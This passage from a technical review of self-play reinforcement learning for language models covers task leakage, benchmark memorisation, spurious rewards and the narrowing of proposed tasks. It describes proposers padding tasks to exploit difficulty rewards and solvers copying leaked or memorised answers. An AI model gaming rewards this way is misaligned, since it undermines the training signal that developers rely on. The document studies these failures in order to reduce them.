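The observed results are somewhat more reliable than the fitted ones, since the run with the Guide was ahead at every point in training. But it was already ahead before the surge of solvable theorems at 4 million generations, so at least part of its lead had another cause. Also, a theorem counts as solved from its first proof onward, so the total can level off but never fall, even if bad tasks make the solver worse.

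The drop in "or" statements is also weak evidence of better tasks, because the rubric gives such statements a zero. The experiment shows convincingly that a proposer rewarded for difficulty can fill its output with needless complexity, and that a judge with the right instructions can prevent this. It doesn't show how much the complexity hurts the solver.

### Removing the target and freezing the proposer

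The target theorem seems to matter more than the Guide. In another run, the proposer had neither, only a fixed request for an interesting theorem from any area of mathematics. It produced many difficult, provable theorems, but the solver did no better on the real theorems than with plain reinforcement learning. The run that lacked only the Guide did substantially better, so its gain must come largely from showing the proposer theorems the solver has not yet proved.

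Bailey and colleagues also tried a frozen proposer, again without the Guide. AlphaProof, Google DeepMind's theorem-proving system, uses a fixed model in this role. A frozen proposer can't learn to exploit its reward, and this run beat plain reinforcement learning. But the solver gradually mastered the kinds of theorem that the proposer could write, so fewer of them were useful for training, and the method reverted to plain reinforcement learning on the real theorems. The run finished behind even the one whose trained proposer had learned to write long chains of "or".

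The solver can also keep the proposer from learning. When Bailey and colleagues trained the solver with CISPO, a method that compares attempts at the same problem, its attempts soon became nearly identical. Pass rates clustered at 0 and 1, where the proposer gets no reward, so the proposer stopped learning. The final solve rate was essentially the same as for CISPO without self-play. A difficulty reward therefore works only if the solver's attempts still vary, however good the tasks are.

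### Selecting tasks instead of training the proposer

If training a proposer makes its tasks worse and a frozen proposer runs out of useful ones, it might help to keep the proposer frozen and select more carefully from what it writes. *Direct Self-Evolving Optimization* (Deng, Wang and Wang, 2026) starts from a known mathematical result about a proposer that is rewarded for difficulty but penalised for departing from its original distribution of tasks, π₀. The optimal proposer writes task *x* with a probability proportional to π₀(*x*) · exp(*r*(*x*)/β), where *r* is the reward and β sets the strength of the penalty. It writes the same tasks as before but favours those with higher rewards. In principle, one can sample from this distribution without changing the proposer's weights.

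In each round, the frozen model writes 2,000 mathematics questions. It then revises each question up to five times, using one of five operations, such as adding a second condition that interacts with the first or asking for the input instead of the output. The current solver answers each revision nine times, and R-Zero's formula turns the agreement among the answers into a score. Deng and colleagues always accept a revision that raises the pool's total score, which includes a penalty for repetition. If a revision lowers the total, they accept it with a probability that shrinks as the drop grows. With their setting of β = 0.1, a revision that lowers the total by 0.22 has about an 11% chance of being accepted. The solver then trains on its own majority answers, much as in R-Zero.

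The table gives average accuracy on seven mathematics benchmarks after three rounds. "No revision" means the solver trained on the frozen model's first drafts.

| Model | Before training | No revision | R-Zero | Direct Self-Evolving Optimization |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OctoThinker-3B | 23.42 | 27.50 | 25.94 | 28.30 |
| Qwen3-4B | 43.63 | 45.68 | 45.93 | 47.57 |
| Qwen3-8B | 44.13 | 51.78 | 52.88 | 53.60 |

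The new method also took 52% to 61% less time than R-Zero, but its lead in accuracy is fragile. With Qwen3-4B, R-Zero was ahead after the first and second rounds, then lost the lead because its score fell from 48.13 to 45.93. Two of the seven benchmarks are editions of the AIME competition with only 30 problems each, so one AIME problem moves the average by almost half a point. On a separate set of 2,000 olympiad-level problems, the three methods scored within a point of one another at every model size, and the unrevised questions gave the best result for Qwen3-4B. These results suggest that training the proposer brought no clear benefit over three rounds.

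Three rounds are too few to show whether the supply of tasks runs out. Each round continued from a solver that had trained for 15 steps. In the first round with Qwen3-4B, 1,029 of the 2,000 unrevised questions had the desired level of agreement, and the average for the next two rounds was about 1,007, so the supply had barely fallen. Bailey and colleagues saw it run out during much longer training, with a different subject and a specialised model, so the two results are compatible.

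Absolute Zero's solver-only run is weaker evidence about the effect of freezing the proposer, because the proposer wasn't trained on proposing but shared the solver's weights, so it changed whenever the solver did.

Selection limits padding in a way that training doesn't, because every round begins with fresh questions from the original model. Needless conditions can build up over at most five revisions and can't carry over to the next round. Within a round, though, the score still measures disagreement. Deng and colleagues print revisions that seem to demand more reasoning. One turns a routine calculation with remainders into a search for the smallest exponent that works, which requires an argument that no smaller one will do. Its score rose from 0 to 0.89, meaning only four or five of the nine answers agreed. But Deng and colleagues acknowledge that higher uncertainty may reflect ill-posed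 tasks as well as harder ones.

Because the proposer needs no training, it can also be a model whose weights are unavailable. When Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote and revised the questions for Qwen3-4B, Qwen3-4B's average score rose from 47.57 to 49.60. Four more correct answers on the 2024 AIME account for almost all of the gain. Qwen3-4B still supplied the answer keys, but the content of the tasks now came from outside its weights.

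## Tasks whose answers are leaked or memorised

A solver can answer a leaked or memorised task without working it out, because the answer is either somewhere in the task or already in the solver's weights. An attempt that copies or recalls the answer earns the same mark as one that reasons its way to it.

### How answers get into tasks

A question is most likely to contain its own answer when the proposer starts from the answer. *Search Self-play* (Lu, Wen et al., 2025) gives the proposer an answer, such as the name "Dr. Will Boyd", and the proposer gathers facts with a search engine and writes a question. The solver has to find the original answer by searching, so a simple rule discards any question that includes it.

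A rule of this kind can miss variants of the answer. A question that mentions "William Boyd" doesn't contain the string "Dr. Will Boyd", but the language model that marks the attempts compares meanings and would probably accept either name. The system's other main check gives the solver the pages that the proposer found, mixed with some unrelated ones, and admits the question only if the solver can answer it from them without searching. This keeps out questions with no supported answer, but a question that leaks its answer passes even more easily than a sound one.

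Multiple-choice questions can give away their answers when the wrong options are implausible. If a question about the boiling point of a solvent offers 78 °C, −900 °C, 40,000 °C and "about a metre", a solver with no knowledge of the solvent will still choose 78 °C. Liu and colleagues have SPICE's proposer test its own question as a student would. They also tell it to make the options similar in length, give all numbers in the same units, and avoid words such as "always" that make an option sound wrong.

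A single line of code can leak a task's answer. If the task asks for a program's output, the program might contain forty lines of loops and then the comment "returns 17", or a special case that returns 17 for exactly the input in the task.

A constant answer can leak even when the solver can't see the code. *SPADE* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) has the proposer write whole games as Python programs that display a puzzle and check the player's answer. The researchers' prompt includes a warning against a program that accepts "recursive" as the answer to every puzzle. The solver sees only the displayed text, but in the standard setting it plays each game 64 times without help. Once the solver has given the right word in a few attempts, training can teach it to repeat that word.

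Tool use makes some copying unavoidable. To book a table, a program needs the time and the number of guests, and the user has to supply them. *Tool-R0* (Acikgoz, Qian and colleagues, 2026) gives the proposer part of its reward only if every value in the correct call, apart from true/false and empty values, appears word for word in the user's request. This stops the proposer from requiring values that the solver could not know, but it also discourages requests whose values must be inferred. The proposer loses that part of the reward for "Book a table for two couples", because the correct call needs the number 4, which isn't in the request. It keeps the reward for "Book a table for 4". The second request gives the solver almost no practice in working out what a user means, though the solver must still choose the right tool and put each value in the right field, which may be exactly the skill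 that the training is for.

In software repair tasks, the proposer breaks a working program and the solver has to fix it. The files around the task can contain the answer. Programmers usually keep code in a repository that records every earlier version, and if the solver can access that history, it can restore the last working version without understanding the fault. Even if the history is deleted, the solver may find an intact copy elsewhere, such as in an installed package.

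### When a difficulty reward removes a leak

If the solver uses a leak in every attempt, the pass rate is 1. The proposer's reward is then 0 in Absolute Zero, R-Zero and Search Self-play, and only 0.04 in SPICE. Training therefore makes such tasks rarer, even though nothing in the system detects the leak.

The outcome is different when the solver notices the leak only some of the time. If *s* is the chance that an attempt uses the leak and *q* is the chance that the solver would otherwise solve the task, the pass rate is *s* + (1 − *s*)*q*. When *s* is 0.375 and *q* is 0.2, the pass rate is one half, and the task earns the full reward in both R-Zero and SPICE. In eight attempts, on average, three successes come from the leak and one from reasoning. Each success receives the same credit, so three quarters of the credit goes to using the leak.

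The proposer gets less reward from the leak as the solver learns to exploit it. When *s* reaches 0.9, the pass rate is 0.92 and R-Zero's reward falls to 0.16. But by then the solver has learned to look for comments and odd options, and the proposer can get more reward from a leak that is harder to spot.

A leak can also lead to a reward for proposing an impossible task. In Absolute Zero, the proposer gets no reward for a task that the solver can never solve by reasoning. But if the solver finds the answer in a comment half the time, the proposer gets a reward of 0.5 for the same task, even though the solver has no reasoning to learn from it.

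These calculations assume that difficulty means the pass rate. A system that judges difficulty by length would rate the forty-line program as hard even though a comment gives away the answer. Counting the steps in a model solution has the same weakness, since the solution may go through every loop while the solver only reads the last line. A judge that reads the task without attempting it may also overlook the comment.

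The effect of a judge's score also depends on how the system combines it with the pass rate. If the score multiplies the difficulty reward, an option that *CompassPlay* also mentions, a task that the solver always solves earns no reward, however high the score. Acikgoz and colleagues add the two instead. Their solver rates how well the tool call fits the request from 1 to 5, and the system rescales this rating to between 0 and 1. The difficulty reward also has a maximum of 1. A request whose values can be copied directly should score well on fit, so it keeps that part of the reward even if every attempt succeeds. A harder request with an equally good fit still earns more, which limits the harm from rewarding requests that can be answered by copying.

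Such requests can also end up in the solver's training data. Acikgoz and colleagues keep only tasks on which the solver's answers consistently agree with the proposer's, then mix easy, medium and hard ones. Easy tasks are a legitimate part of a curriculum, but neither step separates a simple request from one whose answer is leaked.

### The few measured leak rates

Published rates for these leaks are scarce. Lu and colleagues describe their filter for questions that contain the answer, but the main account of their method does not report how many it removes. For software repair, *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL* (2025) reports a related failure in self-play that started from the model CWM-sft. When the proposer was simply told to insert bugs, its bugs collapsed into superficial one-line changes. A solver could easily undo such a bug by comparing versions,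 but this finding does not show how often the solver looked up a fix.

SPADE comes closest to reporting a leak rate. In a 400-step run with Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct-2507, the proposer wrote 473 physics games, and the share whose opening text printed the governing formula fell from 25% to 5%. Liu and colleagues attribute the fall to the proposer's training, because its instructions stayed the same throughout and the documents it read showed no trend.

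The formula is only part of the answer, since the player still has to find the right quantities and apply it. The figure also covers only one subject in one run. But it is consistent with the explanation above, that the proposer loses its reward when a leak makes a game too easy.

SPADE's reward also discourages leaks. The proposer writes a hint for each game, and the solver plays both with and without it. The proposer's reward gives a weight of 0.4 to the improvement from the hint and 0.6 to a difficulty reward that is highest for win rates between 40% and 60%. If the opening text already reveals the method, the hint adds little, so the proposer earns less for the improvement.

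A hint can leak the answer. If a game asks for an arbitrary four-digit code and gives no clues, the solver almost always fails without the hint and always succeeds if the hint contains the code. The measured improvement is then close to its maximum even though there is nothing to learn. SPADE's prompt forbids hints that give the exact answer, and the difficulty reward is lower for a game that the solver almost never wins without help. Even so, one published hint comes fairly close to giving the answer. In a task about optical fibres, it gave the solver the pattern of measurements "almost outright", in the paper's words, and the average score rose from 0 to 1.

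*Better LLM Reasoning via Dual-Play* (2025) tested how well a proposer trained with outside reference material could solve problems itself. The proposer did significantly worse than the actual solver, and the paper suggests that it had relied on the material to get its answers right. But a proposer trained without such material also did worse than the solver, so a simpler explanation is that neither proposer had practised solving.

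### Benchmark problems that models know by heart

Searching a task for leaks won't show whether the solver has memorised the answer. The best evidence that models memorise mathematics problems comes from benchmarks, the fixed sets of problems that researchers use to compare models.

In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) cut problems short and let models continue the text. One problem in MATH-500, a benchmark of 500 competition problems, asks how many whole numbers *n* greater than 1 make 2²⁴ a perfect *n*th power. Given only the opening words, which stop before 2²⁴ appears, Qwen2.5-7B wrote the rest of the question word for word and gave the correct answer, 7, while Llama3.1-8B made up a different question.

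The table shows how often each model exactly reproduced the missing text when it saw the first 60% of a problem.

| Benchmark | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama3.1-8B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MATH-500 | 54.6% | 21.2% | 3.8% |
| AMC | 42.2% | 33.7% | 0% |
| AIME 2024 | 20.0% | 13.3% | 0% |
| AIME 2025 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Minerva Math | 0.4% | 0.4% | 0% |
| LiveMathBench (May 2025) | 0% | 0% | 0% |

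Both Qwen models completed many of the older competition problems but none of those from 2025. Qwen2.5-Math-7B correctly answered 53.6% of the shortened MATH-500 problems, compared with 2.4% for Llama3.1-8B. On LiveMathBench, Qwen2.5-Math-7B answered 2% correctly and Llama3.1-8B answered 1%.

A model that has memorised a question hasn't necessarily memorised its answer. It could complete the question from memory and then solve it. Wu and colleagues point to the models' coherent worked solutions as a sign that the training data also included solutions, but a capable model would produce such solutions even if it had recalled only the question. The test shows more clearly that benchmark problems were in the training data (contamination) than that any particular answer came from memory.

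### Rewards that carry no information

Contamination may explain why Shao and colleagues reported that reinforcement learning improved Qwen models on mathematics benchmarks even when the rewards were random. Wu and colleagues reproduced the effect. In one run, they gave each answer a reward of 1 with a probability of one half, whether it was right or wrong. In another, they rewarded answers that matched an incorrect majority answer. Both noticeably raised the MATH-500 accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, but had little effect on that of Llama3.1-8B-Instruct or lowered it.

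Part of the gain was due only to the prompt format. Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored much lower on problems in the standard chat format than on the same problems in plain text, and training mostly brought its score back up to the plain-text level. This does not explain how random rewards can improve a model at all.

Wu and colleagues trace the effect to a limit in the training method that discourages changes that take the probability of a token (a word or piece of a word) outside 0.8 to 1.2 times its old value. For a token with a probability of 0.5, the limits are 0.4 and 0.6, and random pushes up and down roughly cancel. For a token with a probability of 0.85, the upper limit is 1.02, which no probability can reach. Only the lower limit takes effect, so the pushes have a net upward bias. Random rewards therefore strengthen whatever the model was already likely to write, and if that is a memorised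 solution, accuracy rises.

To test this on problems that no model could have seen, the researchers randomly generated arithmetic expressions with between 1 and 20 steps. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 700 problems of 5 steps and, separately, on 700 of 10 steps. With accurate rewards, the model improved steadily and eventually surpassed the best of 16 attempts by the untrained model. With random rewards, training was unstable, and any gains were small on the 5-step problems and faded on the 10-step ones. Rewarding wrong answers instead of right ones made performance collapse.

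Wu and colleagues conclude that contamination, not mathematical skill, explains the gains from random rewards. Their experiment supports this conclusion but doesn't fully separate the effect of memory from that of confidence. By their own account, random rewards strengthen any answer the model is already likely to give, whether it comes from memory or from a well-practised method. Tokens in the 10-step problems typically had a probability of about 0.5, so there were few high-confidence answers for random rewards to strengthen. A better test would use new problems that the model already solves with high confidence.

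Random expressions can also be easier than they look. One printed 5-step example has the value 8,586.000365. Its two squares add up to exactly 8,586, and a nested fraction supplies the rest. Because the reward depends on how close an answer is to the correct one, a solver that ignored the fraction would still earn a reward above 0.999.

*Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) extends the finding to a newer model. Qwen3-8B showed the same signs of contamination as Qwen2.5-Math-7B, while LLaMA and OLMo models showed no memorisation. The changes from uninformative rewards were largest on MATH-500 and Minerva Math, with little or no improvement on LiveMathBench. Word-for-word memory of the questions can't fully explain the gains on Minerva Math, because the Qwen2.5 models that Wu and colleagues tested could complete almost none of that benchmark's questions.

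### What this means for reported self-play gains

Many self-play papers test Qwen models on these same benchmarks. SPICE's benchmarks, for example, include MATH-500, AMC and both AIME years. If training on random rewards can raise a Qwen model's MATH-500 score, a higher score after self-play doesn't establish that the model learned anything from the proposer's tasks.

The concern is greatest for systems that choose the correct answer by a vote among the model's own attempts. Rewarding the most common answer strengthens what the model already tends to say, much as random rewards do. A model that gives a memorised answer in six of ten attempts can learn to give it in nine, which is useful to anyone who wants that answer but is not new reasoning.

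Comparing two self-play methods on the same starting model reduces the problem, since both start with the same memorised answers. But one method may still score higher because it is better at eliciting those answers or at teaching the expected format.

SPICE's detailed scores include an example of how much answer format can matter. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options, the 3-billion-parameter model OctoThinker-3B scored 3.5% before training and 26.8% after 640 iterations. Random guessing would score 25%, so nearly all of that gain could come from learning to name one of the four options. The GPQA-Diamond gain accounts for 2.1 of the 10.5 points by which SPICE raised the model's overall average.

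Other results are harder to explain by memorisation. SPICE also raised the score of the 8-billion-parameter OctoThinker by 11.9 points, and neither OctoThinker model belongs to the Qwen family. With Qwen3-4B-Base, the score rose from 10.3% to 12.2% on AIME 2024 and from 6.7% to 19.1% on AIME 2025. If the gains came from recalling old problems, the 2024 gain should be the larger one. The comparison isn't conclusive, because the AIME sets are small and Qwen3 came out after the 2025 competition.

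The SPADE results include scores on AIME 2026, which Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct-2507 can't have trained on because the model dates from July 2025. After the 400-step run, its score there rose only from 73.5% to 74.4%, while its score on a hard set of automatically generated mathematics puzzles rose from 45.0% to 63.3%. Memory of particular problems probably doesn't explain the second gain, but the puzzles are more similar to the games that the solver trained on than competition problems are.

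The gains in three-digit multiplication that Chen and colleagues reported are some of the clearest evidence that self-play can teach a skill. Self-play reached 94.8%, while a comparison run that rewarded only the format reached 82.6%, with an uncertainty of about eight points. There are 810,000 ordered pairs of three-digit numbers, so a model is unlikely to have memorised most of the products.

### Memory inside the training loop

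A memorised task affects the proposer's reward in the same way as a leaked one. The proposer is rewarded for it only while the solver's recall of the answer is unreliable, and training then makes that recall more reliable.

Memorised answers can also corrupt an answer key chosen by vote. For example, the whole numbers from 1 to 100 famously add up to 5,050, but a task might leave out the number 50, making the correct answer 5,000. If the solver overlooks this change in most of its attempts and answers 5,050, the vote makes 5,050 the key, and the correct attempts receive no reward.

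A question written from a document can also have a memorised answer. At step 480 of SPICE's training, the proposer read a passage about the scale of the solar system and wrote a question about an alien civilisation. The civilisation's moon is 3,475 km wide, orbits at 374,000 km, and exactly covers its star during an eclipse. The star has the same diameter as the Sun. The solver has to choose the distance to the star from 374,000,000 km, 149,600,000 km, 1,391,000,000 km and 74,800,000 km. The correct option, 149,600,000 km, is the Earth's average distance from the Sun, which the solver may have memorised.

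The intended solution uses proportions. The moon and the star look equally large, so the ratio of their distances equals the ratio of their diameters. The Sun's diameter is 1,391,000 km, about 400.3 times the moon's. Multiplying the moon's distance of 374,000 km by 400.3 gives roughly 149.7 million km, which is closest to the second option.

In this report's reading, the question has a shortcut that Liu and colleagues do not mention. The correct option, 149,600,000 km, is the well-known distance from the Earth to the Sun, and the alien moon has the same diameter as our Moon and nearly the same orbital distance. A solver that recognises the solar system under its new name can choose the right option without any calculation. Even the intended method requires the solver to remember the Sun's diameter, which the question doesn't give.

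Liu and colleagues print two attempts at this question. Early in training, the solver guessed that stars are about a thousand times farther away than moons and chose 374,000,000 km, so it didn't simply recognise the answer. Late in training, it set up the proportion and arrived at 149,708,489 km. The exact result is 149,707,626 km, so the solver made a small slip, but copying the familiar distance would be unlikely to produce this figure. Liu and colleagues describe the change as evidence of real reasoning rather than memorisation. That is plausible for the late attempt, but one attempt can't show how the solver reached the answer in others, and the reward is the same whether the solver reasons or recalls the answer.

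### Telling recall from reasoning

Text overlap is the easiest test to run on a large scale. A program compares each proposed task with known benchmarks and, if they are available, with the solver's training texts, and flags long runs of shared words. This finds copied questions but misses translations and paraphrases. It would also miss the alien moon task, whose wording may well be new. Overlap between a model's answers is also weak evidence of memorisation. Wu and colleagues found that answers before and after training overlapped much more on MATH-500 than on random arithmetic, and took this as further evidence of recall. But written solutions to standard problems may resemble one another more than long calculations do, even without memorisation.

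If problems are newer than the model, as with AIME 2026, it cannot have memorised their text. They may still resemble older problems. A new set can also be harder or easier than the old one, so a lower score on it does not by itself prove memorisation. Measuring the same model on both sets before and after self-play is more informative, because it shows whether the gain appears only on the old set.

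A tester can check for both leaked and memorised answers by removing information from the task. If the alien moon's distance is missing, the question has no definite answer, so a solver that still chooses 149,600,000 km did not work it out from the question. In multiple-choice tasks, the tester can hide the question and show only the options. If the solver then does clearly better than chance, the options leak information about the answer. In search tasks, the tester can remove both the search engine and the documents, and a solver that still gives the right name didn't need to search.

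Tests that use partial prompts need a baseline, because some endings are easy to predict. Given the first 80% of each AIME 2025 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed 5 of the 30 exactly and Llama3.1-8B completed 3. Given only the first 60%, neither model completed any.

Changing the numbers tests more directly whether a solver uses the intended method. Halving the alien moon's distance to 187,000 km reduces the star's distance to about 74.9 million km, which matches the fourth option. A solver will switch to that option if it uses proportions, but not if it relies on the familiar distance. The new numbers should be about as hard to work with as the old ones, because otherwise a lower score may only reflect harder arithmetic.

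Testing for memorisation by changing the input is easy in code tasks, because the interpreter can compute the new answer key. In ungrounded self-play, the new key would come from another vote, so if most attempts still give the memorised answer, the solver will appear to have passed.

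## How the range of proposed tasks narrows

The faults described so far affect individual tasks. A collection of sound tasks can also be poor if the tasks are too similar, because a solver that has practiced hundreds of versions of an exercise gains little from another.

Reinforcement learning makes well-rewarded tasks more likely, so a type of task that gets slightly more reward than the others takes up a growing share of the proposer's output. Suppose that questions about dividing polynomials start as a tenth of the output, and that each update multiplies their odds by 1.2. After 20 updates, they make up 81% of it. Once a type is no longer sampled, it gets no reward that could make it more likely again. The difficulty reward doesn't counteract this narrowing, since 500 questions with a pass rate of one half get the same reward whether they need one method or fifty. R-Zero also gives its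 proposer the same prompt every time, which leaves random sampling as the only source of variety.

The solver's learning limits this narrowing somewhat. As the solver learns a pattern, its answers agree more often and the proposer gets less reward for that pattern. But the proposer can change the numbers, add steps, or go back to a pattern from several rounds ago.

R-Zero's repetition penalty is meant to prevent this, but it measures repetition by wording. *Questioning the Questions* (Li, Huang et al., 2026) used GPT-5.6-Sol to group 200 questions by mathematical task. The questions had passed R-Zero's gate in the fifth round with Qwen3-4B-Base. The three largest groups held 59.5% of them. R-Zero's procedure split the largest group into 22 clusters, which weakens the penalty. If such a group made up a fifth of a batch, each of its questions would lose 0.2 as part of a single cluster, but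 only about 0.01 if the group were split into 22 equal clusters.

### Measuring variety

These two questions have no two consecutive words in common:

- "A farm has chickens and rabbits with 35 heads and 94 legs. How many rabbits are there?"
- "Fifty vehicles, all cars or motorcycles, stand on 164 wheels in a garage. Find the number of cars."

Finding the number of rabbits among 35 chickens and rabbits with 94 legs takes the same method as finding the number of cars among 50 motorcycles and cars with 164 wheels. If all 35 animals were chickens, they would have 70 legs. Each rabbit adds two, so the other 24 legs mean 12 rabbits. Similarly, 50 motorcycles would have 100 wheels, and each car adds two, so the other 64 wheels mean 32 cars. *R-Diverse* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar pair to show how different stories can hide the same reasoning.

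Researchers measure variety in several ways, and these can disagree about such a pair.

- *Word overlap.* BLEU, a score from machine translation, counts the short runs of words that two texts share. Self-BLEU compares each question in a set with the others, and a low value means varied wording. The farm and the garage score close to zero, so they count as varied.
- *Vendi score.* An embedding model turns each question into a list of numbers, with similar lists for texts of similar meaning. The Vendi score converts these similarities into an effective number of distinct questions.
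- *Cluster coverage.* Researchers divide a subject into fixed topic clusters and count how many of them the proposer's questions reach. The pair may fall into one cluster or two, depending on whether the embedding reflects the algebra or the setting.

The Vendi score of *n* questions is exp(−Σ λᵢ ln λᵢ), where the λᵢ are the eigenvalues of the questions' pairwise similarity matrix divided by *n*, and add up to 1. For two questions with similarity *s*, the eigenvalues are (1 + *s*)/2 and (1 − *s*)/2. The farm and garage questions therefore count as 1.96 questions if the embedding model gives them a similarity of 0.2, and as 1.38 if it gives them 0.8.

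Rising rewards are a poor substitute for these measures. Over nine rounds of self-play on Absolute Zero's task types, Liu and colleagues tracked the measure of learnable structure described earlier. Between the first two rounds, the proposer's average reward for write-the-program tasks rose from −0.78 to −0.48, but the learnable structure barely grew, from 75.7 to 76.7 thousand bits.

### Blocking part of the vocabulary

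Dineen, RRV and colleagues (2026), in *Vocabulary Dropout for Curriculum Diversity in LLM Co-Evolution*, ran R-Zero's loop for five rounds with Qwen3-4B-Base and Qwen3-8B-Base, three times for each setting. In the ordinary runs, almost all the change came between the first and second rounds. Mean difficulty rose from 0.50 to 0.86 with the 4B model and from 0.71 to 0.92 with the 8B model. After that, mean difficulty, the Vendi score and the learnable structure hardly changed. Self-BLEU stayed flat throughout, so monitoring only the wording would have missed the change.

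Despite the name, a higher "mean difficulty" seems to mean easier questions. Dineen and colleagues compare the figure with 0.7, the highest agreement among the solver's answers that their gate allows, and they describe the danger as a collapse onto trivially easy problems. Changes in the solver may also explain part of the jump. The second round's questions are the first that a trained solver attempts, and training makes its answers more consistent, so agreement could rise even if the proposer wrote the same questions as before.

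By the fifth round of the ordinary 8B run, only 6.4% of the questions fell within the range that earns the proposer a reward. This doesn't fit well with the paper's explanation that the proposer had settled on templates that satisfy the reward. But it could explain why the measures stopped changing, because a proposer has little to learn from when nearly all its questions earn zero.

The remedy is to block a random part of the proposer's vocabulary. For each batch, the system picks a new 15% or 25% of the vocabulary and sets the probability of those tokens to zero, except for tokens needed for the required format. If the token for "polynomial" is blocked, the proposer has to find another phrasing or another subject, and it can't rely on a fixed template because different tokens will be blocked next time. The system blocks tokens both while the proposer trains and while it writes the solver's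 questions. With 25% of the vocabulary blocked, self-BLEU roughly halved and the Vendi score rose by about 15 effective questions at both model sizes.

The effect of masking on the solver depended on model size. With the 8B model, masking 25% of the vocabulary raised the final average on six mathematics benchmarks from 39.4 to 43.8. With the 4B model, masking 15% raised it from 38.3 to 39.3, but masking 25% lowered it to 36.5. The base models, the reward and the solver's training method were the same with and without the mask. The size of the 8B gain is uncertain because the AMC benchmark contributes 1.8 of the 4.4 points, and the AMC score of 40.8 in the run without the mask has a standard error of 7.7.

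The masked proposer also produced more training material, with 1,408 questions passing the gate in the fifth round with the 8B model, compared with 510 in the ordinary run. Dineen and colleagues therefore tested the questions outside the loop by training a fresh Qwen3-4B-Base on those whose answers GPT-5-mini confirmed. It averaged 41.3 on seven benchmarks with the masked proposer's questions and 38.2 with the ordinary ones. The filtering rules out wrong answer keys as the cause of the difference, as far as GPT-5-mini can be trusted. But the masked proposer's questions were also longer and contained more distinct numbers, so variety may not be the whole explanation.

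### Rewarding neglected topics

Prism, the system that Mishra (2026) describes in *Preventing Curriculum Collapse in Self-Evolving Reasoning Systems*, directly rewards coverage of problem clusters. It sorts about 12,500 problems from the MATH training set into 128 fixed clusters, assigns each new question to the nearest one, and keeps a running count of visits across rounds. The MATH problems influence which tasks earn a reward, so Prism has some outside information about the goal, although the proposer doesn't receive the problems' text or answers.

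For a pass rate *p* between 0.5 and 0.9, the proposer's reward is

(1 − |*p* − 0.75| / 0.4) × (1 + 5e^(−*n*/*m*)),

where *n* is the count for the question's cluster and *m* is the average count over all clusters. Outside that range the reward is zero. A question with the ideal pass rate of 0.75 earns 6 in an empty cluster and about 1.03 in a cluster with five times the average count.

Multiplying the two parts stops the proposer from earning anything for a question outside the permitted range. Within the range, variety still competes with difficulty, although Mishra argues that multiplication prevents this. A question with a pass rate of 0.5 in an empty cluster earns 2.25, more than twice as much as the ideal question in the crowded cluster.

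Prism also starts each round's proposer from the latest solver instead of the previous proposer, to discard habits built up in earlier rounds.

Mishra compared the systems over four rounds with Qwen3-4B-Base. The untrained model's questions fell into 89 of the 128 clusters, R-Zero's into 65, and Prism's into 107. A single cluster held 951 of R-Zero's questions, almost all about whether one polynomial divides another. One of the printed examples also has no answer. The problem is to find the smallest *n* such that *xⁿ* + 1 is divisible by *x*² + *x* + 1, but the roots of *x*² + *x* + 1 are cube roots of 1, and no power of them equals −1.

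Prism averaged 52.5 across the seven reported benchmarks, and R-Zero averaged 49.9. Mishra kept the solver's training method the same but both added the coverage bonus and raised the reward's target pass rate from 0.5 to 0.75, and the published comparisons don't separate the effects of these two changes. The R-Zero baseline is also doubtful, because Mishra describes it as a new run under identical conditions, but its scores on five benchmarks match those listed for R-Zero in *R-Diverse* to two decimal places. If the scores come from the original R-Zero paper, other training conditions may have differed too.

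Mishra tested the parts of Prism separately on MATH-500, which comes from the same collection as the clusters. R-Zero scored 79.60. Adding only the coverage reward raised this to 80.46, adding only the restart from the solver lowered it to 79.12, and adding both raised it to 81.02, a gain of about seven problems out of 500. The gain depends on the weight of the coverage reward, which is 5 by default. The score was 78.32 with a weight of 1 and 78.80 with a weight of 8, both below R-Zero.

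### Remembering earlier rounds

*R-Diverse* identifies two ways that questions can seem more varied than they are. If the repetition penalty compares questions only within a batch, the proposer can reuse patterns from earlier rounds. If the penalty depends on wording, the proposer can retell the same problem with a different story.

To address both, R-Diverse compares how questions are solved and keeps a memory of past questions. A separate model, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, translates each question into a short Python program with neutral variable names. The farm and garage questions both become a program that solves *x* + *y* = *a* and 2*x* + 4*y* = *b*. An embedding model then measures how similar the program is to those in memory. The penalty is half the amount by which the highest similarity exceeds 0.5, plus half the amount by which the average exceeds 0.25. A question with a highest similarity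 of 0.9 and an average of 0.35 loses 0.25, half of the maximum difficulty reward in this version of the loop.

Li, He and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base and Qwen3-8B-Base for five rounds. The 4B model's average on seven mathematics benchmarks rose from 42.58 to 52.59, and the 8B model's rose from 49.18 to 56.46. R-Zero's best averages were 49.07 and 54.69, respectively. With the 4B model, R-Zero's average peaked in the third round and fell to 42.9 by the fifth, close to its starting value.

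GPT-4o also judged whether new questions duplicated earlier ones. The share it marked as duplicates rose from 71% to 84% for R-Zero and fell from 59% to 53% for R-Diverse. The trends are more informative than the levels, which are high partly because GPT-4o was told to call a question a duplicate when in doubt.

The two systems used the same starting models and basic loop but trained the solver differently. R-Diverse drew 30% of the solver's questions from memory to reduce forgetting. Without this replay, the 4B model's average fell to 51.18. Removing only the memory penalties lowered it to 49.88, and removing only the program comparison lowered it to 50.50. Memory seems to account for much of the improvement.

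Lee, Nam and colleagues (2026), in *OCNR*, also attribute the late fall in accuracy to a return to familiar problems. Their proposer loses reward for questions that a "Seen Detector" classifies as similar to past training problems. For each question, the detector averages the numbers in the solver's last layer. It learns a central point around which the training questions lie, and counts a question far from that point as new. The detector measures only unfamiliarity, so it could count a confused question as new just as easily as an original one.

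### When variety does not help

The remedies above all rest on the assumption that a wider range of tasks will teach the solver more. *Questioning the Questions* provides the best common test, having rerun several systems for five rounds with the same evaluation. Its own system, R-Quest, both controls repetition and checks validity. The table shows each system's best average on seven mathematics benchmarks.

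| System | Qwen3-4B-Base | OctoThinker-3B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Before training | 46.17 | 24.90 |
| R-Zero | 49.10 | 28.25 |
| OCNR | 49.57 | 28.12 |
| R-Diverse | 49.82 | 28.61 |
| R-Quest | 51.64 | 30.69 |

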